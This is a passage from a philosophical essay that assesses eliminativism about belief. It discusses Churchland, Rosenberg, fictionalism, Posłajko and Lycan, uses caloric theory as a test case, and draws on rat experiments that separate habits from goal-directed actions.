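One answer is that people can use a concept to show that it fails. Mathematicians prove that there is no largest prime number by supposing that there is one and deriving a contradiction. We could likewise start with what folk psychology says about belief, add what neuroscientists discover, and conclude by our present standards that nothing meets the requirements for being a belief. But once we accept that conclusion, we seem to lose the standards that led to it, so an eliminativist needs some other way of saying that one theory has better support than another.

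Devitt and Rey mention two attempts to replace the usual theory of language: Quine's account of speech as behaviour, and Churchland's "state space" semantics, which identifies brain states by their positions in a space of possible activity patterns. Rosenberg draws on later work by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who showed how signals can evolve among creatures as simple as microbes.

Suppose one of two such creatures can detect predators. It releases one of two chemicals at random, and the other creature flees or stays put at random. Whenever a chemical happens to prompt the right response, both do better, and that combination becomes more common through learning or natural selection. Eventually one chemical reliably accompanies predators and makes the other creature flee. This can happen without either creature thinking about predators. Rosenberg hopes to explain human language in the same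 way, as noises that spread because they helped people coordinate and that only seem to have meaning.

Reliability might then serve some of the purposes that justification serves. A chemical that nearly always accompanies predators is a good signal of them whether or not anyone believes anything. But a defender of content can accept every step of Skyrms's account and say that it explains how signals came to be about predators. Rosenberg has to show that it explains only the illusion that they are about predators, and he concedes that attempts to explain content by natural selection came close to succeeding.

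Rosenberg also admits that deflationary truth is not enough for eliminativists. They want to say that neuroscience is better than folk psychology, but calling a theory true in the deflationary sense only repeats what the theory says. He therefore supposes that some real property explains why certain theories predict well, and calls it "eurt", which is "true" backwards. Theories that predict weakly and never improve are "eslaf". Scientists would have to find out what these properties are.

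This is still only a plan for finding a standard. It is also hard to describe a successful prediction without mentioning content. If an astronomer writes that an eclipse will begin at noon, we know which event would count as success only because we know what the sentence means. Rosenberg would have to explain what connects the ink to the eclipse without appealing to meaning. Eliminativists can coherently say that the evidence might one day favour giving up the concept of belief, but they haven't yet worked out what it would mean for evidence to favour anything once people had given it up.

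### What else belief talk is for

People attribute beliefs and desires for many purposes besides explanation. Suppose Ruth promises to phone a candidate's referee by Friday and doesn't. Whether her colleagues blame her depends on whether she forgot, thought someone else had phoned, or wanted the candidate to fail. Rosenberg rejects all such explanations, but he acknowledges that legal and political institutions assume that people are responsible for their actions because their beliefs and desires drive those actions.

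Attributing a belief to someone can also change what they do. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, gives the example of someone who says that a team will lose and then bets on that team. You could decide that they don't really believe it will lose, or you could stand by the attribution and tell them to change the bet or explain themselves. With a medical diagnosis, you don't have the second option. If you think someone has COVID and the test is negative, you have to withdraw the diagnosis, because arguing with the patient won't change whether they have it.

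Zawidzki builds on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that people take on commitments when they make statements. Someone who says that Cleveland is north of Columbus is also committed to Columbus being south of Cleveland, and others will object if the speaker denies it. We can predict what people will say and do partly because others have trained them to live up to such commitments. If Martin's colleagues tell him that someone who thinks women and men are equally intelligent shouldn't rank applicants as he does, he may start ranking them fairly. Their attribution of that belief to him would then fit him better than it did before they complained.

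Zawidzki claims that contrary behaviour never forces us to withdraw an attribution of belief. That is plausible when the attribution serves as a demand. But if Martin keeps ranking women lower for years, his colleagues will be bad at predicting his votes until they change their minds about what he believes.

Do these uses show that people have beliefs? According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Churchland replied in 1993 that folk theories typically have many functions besides explanation and prediction, and that these don't protect the things they posit from elimination. A diagnosis of demonic possession, for example, could tell a family whom to ask for help and why they shouldn't blame the sufferer, even though there were no demons.

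The reply works if beliefs, like demons, would have to exist independently of the practice of attributing them, but not if the practice creates them. If everyone accepts certain coins as payment, there is money, and if people hold one another to what they say, there are commitments. Zawidzki suggests that believing something may likewise be occupying a social role, in which case holding people to their beliefs would help create those beliefs. He accepts that this greatly revises the ordinary concept, since people don't usually think of their beliefs as social roles. The suggestion also fits some beliefs better than others. Anna, alone in her flat, can believe that someone is knocking without telling anyone, although Zawidzki could say that others would hold her to it if she did.

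Unless belief is a social role, then, the social uses of belief talk mainly show how much people would lose by giving it up, and that would depend on what replaced it. Rosenberg reports that neuroscientists can use the firing of cells in a rat's brain to tell where the rat is and predict which path it will choose. But nobody could use such readings to hold a colleague to a promise.

People may be able to give up part of the concept of belief more easily than all of it. In *Unreal Beliefs*, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski (2025) introduce a collection of essays in which Annemarie Kalis argues that people in different cultures explain actions in very different ways. Many of these practices don't seem to involve inner causes, and the people who follow them get on well with one another. If Kalis is right, people could probably stop thinking of beliefs as inner causes without losing the ability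 to promise, blame and object. But that would only revise the concept, and people would still talk about what others think.

### Keeping the talk as make-believe

Mental fictionalists want to keep talking about beliefs and desires without committing themselves to the existence of such states. Tamás Demeter, Ted Parent and Adam Toon published a collection on mental fictionalism in 2022, and Toon defended a version of it in *Mind as Metaphor* (2023). He argues that when we say Anna thinks someone is knocking, we speak as if she had a representation in her head, much as children act as if a doll were crying. The pretence is a convenient way to pick out patterns in her behaviour.

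Talking about Anna's beliefs is like saying that someone has a broken heart. No cardiologist could prove that remark wrong, and according to Toon, no neuroscientist could prove us wrong about Anna. He agrees with eliminativists that the inner states don't exist, but he sees no reason to stop talking about them, because he thinks nobody meant the talk literally.

William Ramsey, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, raises two objections. The first is that people don't seem to be pretending. Suppose a defence lawyer argued that the client can't have acted on the beliefs and desires the prosecution alleges, because such states aren't real and never cause behaviour. Most of us would find this absurd, but if we had been pretending all along, we should find it sensible. Fictionalists could reply that people pretend without realising it, but Ramsey finds it hard to see how anyone could.

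His second objection is that pretending seems to require mental states. A child who pretends that a doll is crying knows that it isn't. Similarly, Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski report the worry that people must take different attitudes to statements about the world and statements about a fiction to tell them apart. Fictionalism would then face much the same charge of self-refutation as eliminativism.

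Toon answers by treating pretence as a social practice with its own rules, and so as a form of behaviour. Ramsey doubts that an account of behaviour could distinguish metaphorical from literal speech. It probably can in easy cases, since someone who says that an athlete is on fire doesn't try to put the fire out. But the same test counts against Toon's view of belief. Lawyers call witnesses to establish what a defendant knew, and judges give longer sentences because of what defendants intended. In such cases people behave as though they mean their attributions literally. So if Toon's answer to the second objection works, it makes the first harder to answer.

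A fictionalist could instead recommend pretence as a policy. If scientists ever showed that there were no beliefs, people could agree to go on talking as if there were. Ramsey's first objection wouldn't apply, because the fictionalist wouldn't be claiming that people already pretend. People would also lose much less than if they dropped the words, although it might be hard to stay angry with someone over an intention that everyone regarded as imaginary.

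### Beliefs that exist without being real

In *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), Posłajko tries to preserve belief talk without treating it as pretence. Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski say his thesis is that beliefs exist but are not real. Posłajko uses "real" to mean belonging to a natural kind. Chairs exist, since it is often true that something is a chair, but they aren't a natural kind. He thinks the same is true of beliefs, so he would keep the concept and drop only the assumption that beliefs are inner causes.

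After this revision, people would attribute beliefs to identify reasons that might justify an action, but no longer to find its causes. They currently do both. If Ruth's colleagues asked why she had voted for a candidate, they would be asking what reasons might justify her vote, not what had caused it.

That may be a bigger loss than it seems. In Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski's collection, Piotr Kozak argues that rules of reasoning can guide people only if their beliefs about the rules influence what they do. Suppose a colleague points out that Martin's rankings conflict with his stated opinion, and Martin changes them. The obvious explanation is that he has come to believe that they conflict. Posłajko replies that criticism may train people to reason better through processes that involve no intention to follow a rule. He admits that this might be a lot to give up. It does seem a lot, since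 people sometimes change their minds within seconds of hearing an objection that is new to them, which doesn't look like the result of training.

Zawidzki thinks Posłajko has given up too early on the idea that beliefs are a natural kind. On Richard Boyd's account, a natural kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism holds together, as natural selection does for a species. Posłajko doubts that any mechanism in the brain does this for belief. But Zawidzki suggests that the mechanism could be natural selection, which tends to produce animals whose behaviour makes sense from Dennett's intentional stance, or the social pressure to live up to what one says. He also argues that the category of belief supports surprising predictions. For instance, a detective who keeps track of what a suspect knows may be able to trick the suspect into an incriminating decision.

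Posłajko answers that very little follows from the fact that someone believes something. In an example he borrows from Crispin Wright, one person who believes the sea is cold will refuse to bathe, while another will plunge in joyously. But the detective doesn't rely on a single belief. The law that explained why Anna looked through the peep-hole involved a desire as well, and once we know who likes cold water, we can predict fairly well who will swim. Wright's example shows that a belief by itself is a poor guide to behaviour, but beliefs and desires together may still be a good one.

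Zawidzki also argues that any scientific account of belief will have to revise the ordinary concept, because that concept is a jumble. He says most people are dualists who don't think of beliefs as computational states. They treat beliefs as causes, but they also attribute beliefs to make demands. Representationalists keep the causal role and ignore the demands, while an account based on commitments keeps the demands and ignores the causal role. Philosophers call the deliberate redesign of concepts conceptual engineering, and the choice between designs depends partly on what we most want to use the concept for.

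Conceptual engineers can reasonably abandon a concept if its mistaken parts can't be separated from its useful ones. Posłajko thinks they can be separated in the concept of belief, since people could keep attributing beliefs for the same reasons as now but stop inferring inner causes. But he also thinks people are strongly disposed to make that inference, so the old word might keep misleading them however carefully philosophers redefined it. This is a good reason to consider a new word, but if people used it to promise, blame and object as they now use "belief", they might soon start making the same inference from it.

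## What would justify elimination

People might never be able to stop talking about beliefs, even if there were none. The arguments about inconsistent behaviour, neurons and networks each challenge one feature of belief, but Churchland's 1981 argument is broader. He judged folk psychology as scientists would judge any other theory, by how much it explains, whether it is improving, and how well it fits with neighbouring sciences. He thought it did badly on all three.

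### Churchland's complaints

Folk psychology does little to explain why people sleep, what mental illness is, or how someone can hit a moving car with a snowball. Churchland thought learning was an especially bad case. Folk psychology describes learning as storing and using beliefs, but babies have to learn to store and use beliefs in the first place, and they can't learn this by already doing it.

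In *Folk Psychology is Here to Stay*, Horgan and Woodward (1985) reply that a theory of why people act as they do needn't also explain sleep or muscular coordination. Scientists have often been wrong about what a theory ought to cover. Eighteenth-century chemists expected one theory to explain both how metals form compounds and why they shine, and critics faulted Lavoisier's theory for explaining only the compounds. Horgan and Woodward add that psychologists have built detailed theories of perception, memory and learning from concepts much like belief.

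This reply is more convincing for snowballs than for memory, since people use folk psychology all the time to say what someone has remembered or forgotten. Still, a theory that can't explain how memory works may be incomplete without being false. Churchland himself said these failures didn't yet show that folk psychology is false.

He also complained that folk psychology has made no progress. The ancient Greeks used essentially the same one, and he thought we explain people with it hardly any better than Sophocles did. Horgan and Woodward doubt this. People now explain behaviour more by situation and less by fixed character than eighteenth-century Europeans did, and they are readier to mention unconscious motives. Besides, most people who use folk psychology, like detectives, aren't trying to discover new laws. People have been saying for thousands of years that a rock broke a pot or that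 a camel died for lack of water, and the age of these explanations is no reason to doubt them.

Churchland could answer that there is no backlog of unsolved problems about broken pots. He allowed that a perfect theory would not need to change, but thought folk psychology had too many gaps for that to excuse its lack of progress. His point would be stronger if psychologists had tried to fill the gaps with concepts like belief and always failed. But Horgan and Woodward report that theories using such concepts have made surprising predictions that experiments confirmed.

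Churchland gave most weight to folk psychology's isolation from the other sciences. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience support one another and already explain a good deal about how people sense and move. Beliefs and desires have no place in this account, and Churchland saw little prospect of matching them to anything in it.

Horgan and Woodward agree that a neat match is unlikely, because nobody designed folk psychology to fit modern neuroscience, but they deny that beliefs need one. On Donald Davidson's view, each particular mental event is a brain event, although no general laws connect kinds of mental event with kinds of brain event. Ruth's decision to vote yes could then be a brain event, even if the same decision in someone else was a different kind of brain event. *What Price Neurophilosophy?* makes a similar point about classical genetics, the study of inherited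 traits. Biologists could not reduce it to molecular genetics, but this gave them no reason to eliminate it.

### How to defend alchemy

Churchland used alchemy to answer the claim that beliefs belong to a different level of description from neurons. Alchemists explained the properties of materials by four spirits, called mercury, sulphur, yellow arsenic and sal ammoniac. They thought the spirit of mercury made metals shine and melt. When chemists began to explain the same properties by atoms, they found nothing that matched the spirits.

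Churchland imagined an alchemist who refuses to give up alchemy and says that a material has the spirit of mercury as long as it reflects light, melts when heated and combines with certain other materials, whatever it is made of. Chemists can't refute that by studying atoms, since alchemy now describes a more abstract level. The same trick would save phlogiston or any other theory, so Churchland concluded that it can't be a good defence of folk psychology.

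Churchland was right that describing something abstractly doesn't make it real. Horgan and Woodward need only the weaker claim that beliefs could exist without matching anything in neuroscience, and his story about alchemy doesn't count against that. But a defender of belief also needs a positive reason to accept folk psychology that an alchemist couldn't give for alchemy, and the obvious candidate is that folk psychology works.

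### The argument from success

Suppose a stranger phones you and says, "I'll be at your airport on the 3 p.m. flight." You go to the airport at three, and the stranger is there. Fodor (1987), in *The Persistence of the Attitudes*, uses this example to show how good folk psychology is. You work out what the stranger intends from the sounds they make, then use that to predict where their body will be several days later. Physicists have no practical way to make the same prediction.

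De Brigard (2007), in *What Was I Thinking?*, sets out the reasoning behind such examples, borrowing a label from the philosopher Philip Kitcher:

1. Folk psychology is a successful theory.
2. If a theory is successful, it is true.
3. So folk psychology is true.

Eliminativists mostly attack the claim that folk psychology is successful. Churchland suspected that people apply it only where it works and force their interpretations to fit. A related charge is that its laws are empty. People who say that they will be on a flight usually intend to be on it, but not if they are lying, talking in their sleep or quoting someone else. If the law holds only "other things being equal", perhaps it means only that they intend to be on the flight unless they don't.

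Fodor replies that geologists have the same problem. A winding river wears away its outer bank, unless the river freezes or dries up, or someone dams it. Geologists can't list every exception in geological terms, because dams and weather aren't part of geology, but the law is still informative about rivers. Likewise, a stroke may stop someone from recognising a friend, and a neurologist can explain the exception even though a folk psychologist can't.

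The airport example also answers the suspicion about forced interpretations well. You made the prediction about someone you had never met, and it could easily have failed. Alchemists had much less success to point to. According to Churchland, what control they had over materials came from craft knowledge passed from master to apprentice, and the theory of spirits mostly followed that practice.

Folk psychology relies heavily on theory. Fodor's example is Hermia in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who suspects Demetrius of killing his rival, Lysander. There is no psychological law that people kill their rivals. Hermia can rely on people wanting their rivals to come to grief, but she then has to consider what else Demetrius wants and what he thinks he can do about Lysander. She can infer a possible murder from the rivalry only by attributing several unobservable mental states to Demetrius.

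The claim that successful theories are true is weaker, and false as a general rule, since chemists who believed in phlogiston also made correct predictions. De Brigard points out that Churchland needs the claim that unsuccessful theories are false. This isn't safe either, because people may not know how to apply a true theory. So success is good evidence that beliefs exist, but it doesn't rule out a better explanation.

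### The record of other folk theories

Some eliminativists argue from history, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They say that people's untutored theories of physics, biology and disease all turned out to be badly wrong, and that the mind is harder to understand than any of these, so people probably got the mind wrong too.

Horgan and Woodward's pots and camels partly answer the argument by showing that not all folk theorising fails. A worse problem for the argument is that after most of these failures, people revised their theories but still believed in the things the theories were about. Churchland's own list of false common-sense views illustrates this. People thought that everything falls in one preferred direction in space, that a body's weight belongs to it alone, that moving objects stop when nothing pushes them, and that the sphere of the heavens turns once a day.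 Physicists rejected all four views, but things still fall, bodies still have weight and objects still move, and only the sphere of the heavens turned out not to exist.

Given this record, we should expect folk psychology to contain some large mistakes about belief, but we have much less reason to expect that nobody believes anything.

### Five conditions

An eliminativist would have to meet the following conditions. Philosophers have argued for some of them directly, and others are reconstructed from how the two sides argue.

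1. Belief–desire explanations are false even of ordinary adult actions.
2. What turns out to be false is something that the concept of belief requires.
3. Nothing comes near enough to being a belief at any level of description.
4. A rival explanation does better, and also explains why the old one worked as well as it did.
5. People can meet their other needs for the concept in some other way, or do without.

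**Ordinary actions.** Eliminating belief would require showing that beliefs don't explain ordinary actions. This condition is reconstructed from De Brigard's reply to Churchland, that people introduced words like "belief" to make sense of one another's behaviour, so the words should be judged by how well they do that. If belief explained nothing about newborn babies or sleepwalkers, we could restrict it to everyone else. Churchland would object to this emphasis, since he also counts folk psychology's failure to explain sleep and visual illusions against it. But if Anna goes to the door because she believes that someone is knocking, there is at least one belief, even if folk psychology can't explain sleep. The condition is therefore necessary for showing that there are no beliefs. It isn't sufficient, because Anna might have beliefs that don't explain her actions.

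**What the concept requires.** Fodor stipulates that a psychological theory accepts beliefs and desires only if it includes states that can be true or false, or fulfilled or frustrated, that have causal powers, and that largely obey common-sense generalisations. The last requirement makes elimination easier than under Posłajko's two conditions, because showing that most of the generalisations are false would be enough. Without some such requirement, every discovery would lead us only to revise our view of beliefs and desires. Lycan's causal-historical view of reference in effect rules out any fixed list of requirements.

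Jones, Mulaire and Stich (1991), in *Staving Off Catastrophe*, use the word "phlegmatic" to illustrate what is at stake. We still call calm people phlegmatic, although nobody now thinks that they have too much phlegm. We could keep the word "belief" in the same way, to describe how people are, after giving up the idea that beliefs explain what they do. Jones and colleagues think that beliefs of that sort wouldn't be worth arguing over. A dispositionalist would disagree and say that a phlegmatic person really is phlegmatic.

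To show that there are no beliefs, we would have to establish what the concept of belief requires and that nothing comes near enough to meeting those requirements. The "near enough" condition comes from Lewis's account of how terms refer, and the encyclopedia includes it in its definition of eliminativism. Searching among brain cells isn't enough, because the state might appear only in a more abstract description. Churchland accepted that the correct account of the mind might well be abstract, but he thought it would resemble folk psychology only about as much as modern chemistry resembles alchemy.

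Horgan and Woodward, who defend folk psychology, say it would be false if the psychologist B. F. Skinner's most radical ideas were correct and what people do depended only on their history of rewards and punishments, with no inner states like beliefs in between. Even then, a dispositionalist might insist that some of the resulting patterns of behaviour are beliefs.

Van der Burg and Eardley hold that a completed neuroscience would warrant elimination if it were true and successful in use. They note that Churchland has only promised such a science. It would have to do more than predict how bodies move. Ruth can vote by raising her hand, nodding or ticking a box, and these movements have little in common except that each is a way of voting. Fodor makes the same point about a burnt child avoiding a fire, because which movements count as avoiding it depends on where the child and the fire are.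 A theory that couldn't group such movements together would fail to explain what folk psychology explains.

In principle, eliminativists could reject belief without a rival theory, just as a detective can clear a suspect who has a good alibi without knowing who committed the crime. But nobody has found an observation that would rule out belief directly, so in practice eliminativists need a rival theory.

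The rival should also explain why the old theory worked, since otherwise that success remains a reason to accept the old theory. Churchland imagined how a future neuroscience might do this. It would describe a person's inner state as a "solid" in a space of four or five dimensions. A sentence the person was ready to assert would be a one-dimensional projection of the solid, like a shadow on a wall. Sentences would carry some information about inner states, which would explain why folk psychology is roughly useful, but they would leave out most of the detail.

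Eliminativists face a difficulty here. If one of these solids makes Anna say "Someone is knocking", sends her to the door, and carries information about the person outside, then it sounds rather like a belief with some unfamiliar extra properties. The more closely a rival theory ties its own states to the beliefs we attribute, the more likely it is that some of those states are near enough to beliefs to count as beliefs. Eliminativists need a rival theory that explains the success of belief talk by something clearly unlike belief.

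**The other uses.** This condition is also a reconstruction, and it concerns only whether people should drop the word. Churchland thought that even a complete victory for neuroscience might not change everyday talk, because habits are hard to change. Van der Burg and Eardley note that he still relies on neuroscientists developing ideas that ordinary people could use.

Churchland also described how people might abandon belief talk altogether. The two halves of a human brain exchange information through a cable of about 200 million fibres. If each fibre could be in either of two states every second, the cable would carry at least 200 million bits per second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. If engineers could link separate brains similarly, people might give up speech and stop thinking of one another as having beliefs. But replacing speech with a faster method of communication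 would not be evidence that beliefs had never existed.

### A successful theory that scientists eliminated

Caloric is a good test of these conditions because it was much more successful than demons or the alchemists' spirits. In the late eighteenth century, Lavoisier and many others held that heat was caused by a weightless fluid, which Lavoisier named caloric. According to the theory, its particles repelled one another and were attracted to ordinary matter. Caloric flowed from hot things to cold ones, and things expanded when heated because more caloric entered them.

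The caloric theory made good predictions. If you mix a kilogram of water at 80°C with a kilogram at 20°C, the caloric spreads out evenly and none disappears, so the mixture should reach 50°C, as it very nearly does. Pierre-Simon Laplace also used the theory to correct Newton's calculation of the speed of sound, which was about 15% too low. He realised that a sound wave warms the air it compresses, which a caloric theorist could explain as compression releasing caloric. The correction multiplies Newton's figure by the square root of about 1.4. For air at 0°C, that raises the speed from 280 metres per second to about 331, the correct value.

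Caloric theory had trouble explaining the heat produced by friction. In 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon with a blunt tool produced heat for as long as the work went on. If caloric was a fluid that nobody could create, the metal should eventually have run out of it. In the 1840s James Joule showed that a fixed amount of mechanical work always produces the same amount of heat. Physicists came to explain heat by the motion of molecules and dropped caloric.

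Caloric meets the condition about what the concept requires, because it was supposed to be a substance that could not be created or destroyed. It also meets the condition that nothing comes near enough, since moving molecules are not an extra fluid. The rival theory was better, and it explained why caloric had worked. When hot and cold water mix and no mechanical work is done, the cold water gains as much energy as the hot water loses, so heat behaves like a fluid that is never lost. Eliminativists need this kind of explanation, which accounts for the success of caloric without including anything like it. Physicists also had few other uses for the concept that they would miss.

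Evidence from an unusual case could meet the condition about ordinary cases if it showed that belief–desire explanations were also false of Anna and Ruth. An eliminativist needn't show that folk psychology predicts ordinary actions badly. Caloric theorists could explain kettles and mixed water, and the decisive evidence against them came from cannon. It counted against caloric everywhere because they had used one fluid to explain all heat. Evidence that applies this widely is harder to find against belief, because the habits and odd reactions that psychologists study may well have different causes from ordinary actions.

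Physicists gave up caloric but kept heat. People had used the word "heat" long before anyone proposed that it was a fluid, and they could keep using it after the fluid was rejected. "Caloric" named only that proposed explanation. *In Defence of Folk Psychology* begins from the discovery that there was no caloric, phlogiston or ether, and denies that beliefs and desires might also turn out not to exist. Whether that is right depends largely on whether "belief" is more like "heat" or "caloric". An inner sentence in a language of thought looks like caloric, because theorists proposed it to explain something familiar. For a dispositionalist, belief itself is more like heat. The common-sense view seems to fall somewhere between the two, because people find beliefs familiar and also take them to be inner causes.

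### Dropping beliefs for lack of warrant

These requirements may be too strict. On Hensel's reading of Churchland, an eliminativist needs only good reason to doubt that folk psychology is even roughly true, and doesn't have to show that there are no beliefs. If we have such reason, we have no warrant for the things folk psychology posits, and we should remove them from our account of what exists. Hensel regards the effects on ordinary language as a side issue.

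If this is right, an undercutting argument would be enough to justify elimination, but the conclusion would be weaker than the one that made eliminativism notorious. Nysha lost her evidence of monarchs in Namibia, but she still can't say that there are none there. Likewise, someone who stops positing beliefs for lack of warrant still can't say that there are no beliefs, or that Lincoln had no reason for signing the Emancipation Proclamation.

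Failing to find something can be evidence that it is absent, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the search was to find it. Suppose you think it is 50% likely that your keys are in a drawer. If you search so thoroughly that you would find them 95% of the time, and they don't turn up, the chance that they are there falls to about 5%. If you only glance inside, and would notice them 20% of the time, it falls to about 44%. Neuroscientists don't yet agree on what a belief would look like in the brain, so their failure to point to one is fairly weak evidence that beliefs don't exist.

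Philosophers also disagree about which side has to provide the evidence. Jones and colleagues think critics of folk psychology must show that no respectable science could include states like beliefs, and that Fodor doesn't have to show that one could. Hensel's Churchland would disagree, because scientific realists, as Hensel describes them, accept a theory's posits only when the theory is highly successful and approximately true. But the airport example is evidence of folk psychology's success, so Churchland still has to show that this success isn't good evidence of truth. The best way to do that, as with caloric, is to produce a better explanation.

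Hensel's argument is stronger when applied to what belongs in a scientific theory. A psychologist may reasonably leave beliefs out of a theory until there is a good account of them, without claiming that Anna has never believed anything.

### Granny wants a beer

Lycan thinks that no argument for eliminativism could succeed. He adapts a method that G. E. Moore used against philosophers who denied that material objects exist. Moore pointed out that if they were right, he had no hands. He was much more certain that he had hands than of any of their premises, so he concluded that at least one premise was false, even if he couldn't say which.

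Lycan does the same with beliefs. Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa. An eliminativist has to deny this, with an argument that has several premises. Some may be established science, but Lycan says at least one must be a philosophical principle that leads from the science to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. He thinks no such principle could be as credible as the claim about Granny.

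The reasoning is sound as far as it goes. Suppose you are 99% sure that Ruth has beliefs, and someone offers you a valid argument with three premises that she has none. You can be at most 1% sure that all three premises are true, so you must give at least one of them a probability of no more than 67%, however plausible each looked on its own. In the argument from Network A, the obvious premise to doubt is that beliefs must be stored separately. Another is Hilary Kornblith's principle, which Tümkaya quotes, that we should accept our everyday picture of the world only to the extent that it is part of the scientific one. Applied strictly, this principle would count against chairs and legally binding sales as well as beliefs.

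Neither Moore nor Lycan treats common sense as beyond correction. Explorers and astronomers corrected it, for example, when they showed that the Earth isn't flat. Lycan also answers the usual comparison of belief and desire with witchcraft and alchemy. He counts as common sense only the sort of thing every normal person believes every day, such as that the sun is shining or that they had breakfast before lunch, and alchemy never had that status.

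Ann Wilbur MacKenzie objected that an eliminativist might not need philosophical premises. Suppose linguists discovered that "Granny believes there is beer" means, among other things, that Granny has a live turtle in her brain. Biologists could then establish that nobody has any beliefs. Lycan replies that eliminativists face a trade-off. If "believes" meant only that someone is disposed to say certain things, that account of its meaning would be plausible, but scientists could hardly show that nobody has such a disposition. If it meant that someone has a brain state with a certain content, scientists might be able to show that no such states exist, but few people would accept that the word means this. This trade-off is a serious problem for anyone trying to meet the condition about what the concept requires.

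But Lycan goes too far in saying that claims like the one about Granny will always be more plausible than the premises against them. Unlike Moore's hands, Granny's desire for beer can't be seen, and Lycan accepts that we attribute beliefs and desires as part of a theory that explains what people do. Our confidence in them therefore depends partly on the lack of a better explanation. If neuroscientists found one that also explained why belief talk works so well, as physicists did with caloric, we should no longer be 99% sure about Ruth. It might then be reasonable to accept a philosophical premise that looks far too weak today.

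The line between science and philosophy is also less sharp than Lycan's argument needs. Physicists concluded from Rumford's and Joule's experiments that there was no caloric, but they also had to assume that caloric had to be a fluid that nobody could create. That assumption is about what the concept requires, and nobody thinks it made the conclusion less secure.

Lycan admits that it is odd to call folk psychology an empirical theory while saying that no argument could defeat it. He suggests resolving this by comparing belief with solidity. Physicists found that a granite boulder is mostly empty space, so in one sense it isn't solid, but it obviously is solid in another sense, because it is hard and you can't put your hand through it. Scientists might one day force us to distinguish two senses of "believe" in the same way. Granny would still believe, in the everyday sense, that there was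 beer under the sofa, and she would look for it there, even if she had no belief in the more demanding sense that some philosophers have in mind.

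## Why partial debunking falls short

Cannon-boring experiments helped persuade scientists to abandon caloric, the fluid once thought to be heat. But people have often found that belief and desire don't explain something they had seemed to explain, and have still kept both concepts. They were right to keep them, unless explanations by belief and desire fail for the same reason in all other cases.

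### From angry seas to angry neighbours

Churchland describes the history of folk psychology as a retreat. People in early societies literally believed that the sea felt fury and the moon jealousy. They made sacrifices to calm the gods' passions and looked for omens of how those passions would change. Churchland says people have limited psychological explanations to the higher animals only in the last two or three thousand years. He thinks this retreat should make us suspicious of the whole theory.

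Storms came whether or not anyone had made a sacrifice, and meteorologists can explain them by differences in temperature and pressure. An apology often does calm an angry neighbour, and differences in air pressure don't explain why. The better explanation of storms therefore did nothing to meet the first condition for elimination, that belief–desire explanations are false even of ordinary adult actions.

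Churchland could object that any theory looks good if its supporters may drop every case in which it fails. An astrologer whose clients each left after one bad prediction would soon have only satisfied clients. The objection is a fair warning that when we restrict a concept, we need a reason for drawing the line where we do, apart from the failures themselves. We have such a reason for not attributing beliefs and desires to the sea, which cannot perceive a sacrifice or remember an insult.

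The line is harder to draw among living things. In *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, Heyes and Dickinson (1995) complain that people can explain even a sunflower's turning to the light in terms of what it wants. They argue that nobody can credibly treat such explanations as literally true until scientists and philosophers can say when the explanations are unacceptable.

One example is a pigeon that pecked at a light because the light had always signalled food. The experimenters then made pecking cancel the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so the food came back, the light became attractive again and the pecking resumed. The bird went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If the pigeon had pecked because it wanted food and believed that pecking would produce it, getting food by not pecking should have discouraged pecking, but instead it led the bird to start again.

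Heyes and Dickinson also warn against rejecting belief and desire too quickly, because the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, making a hungry rat thirsty doesn't affect how hard it works for sugar water unless it has previously drunk some while thirsty.

### Pressing a lever for unwanted food

In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. They then injected one group with lithium chloride after it had eaten pellets, which made the rats ill, as Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005) describe in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*. A second group had the same pellets and the same illness, but at different times. The first group came to dislike the pellets, and when both groups got the lever back, it pressed less than the second.

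During this last test, pressing produced nothing. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) explains why this matters. If pellets had still arrived, the rats could have learned to stop because each press led to a nasty taste. But no press had ever produced a pellet they disliked, so they had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are bad. This looks a lot like Anna going to the door because of what she wants and what she thinks will get it.

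Adams reported that rats with much more practice, by contrast, kept pressing the lever for food they would have refused to eat. Other researchers have since repeated this result many times, according to *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*. Psychologists call this a habit. On the usual account, the sight of the lever or the box triggers the press directly, and the food plays no part. Dickinson concluded that the same activity can be an action or a habit, depending on how the animal was trained.

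The explanation "it is pressing because it wants a pellet" is false of the overtrained rats but is still the obvious explanation for the rats with less practice. Eliminating belief and desire would require a rival that explains the behavior better, and a direct link between lever and press does that only for habits. It can't explain why a rat with less practice stops pressing.

Whether an action becomes a habit depends on how predictable the reward is, as well as on the amount of practice. Bouton and his colleagues trained rats to press only while a 30-second tone was on. After 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewarded presses, the rats still pressed less once the pellets had made them ill, although other methods can produce a habit after about 360. Rats did form a habit when they could earn a pellet during every tone, but not when they earned one during only half the tones. Bouton suggests that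 animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward is certain. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* reports that a lack of sensitivity to the reward's value can also appear early in training. Rats ignored the food's loss of value after two or eight sessions, responded to it after 16, and ignored it again after 31.

Passing the test may not show that an animal is acting on what it wants, either. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to do two things in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, to get sugar water. Half the rats became ill immediately afterwards and the others six hours later, too late to put them off the sugar. The next day, the rats that had become ill immediately did less of the second action than the others but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar again after being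 ill made rats do less of the first action but did not affect the second.

Balleine and colleagues conclude that the rat's action nearest the food depends on a simpler kind of learned reaction, while its earlier action depends on what it has learned by tasting. Belief and desire could therefore explain the earlier action but not the later one, even though the rat performs both within a couple of seconds.

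### Habits in people

One experiment seemed to find the same effect of practice in people. Participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of food, then ate one of them until they were tired of it. Those with one day's practice pressed less for that food, while those with three days' practice kept pressing. But three later studies failed to reproduce the difference, and *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to induce habits experimentally.

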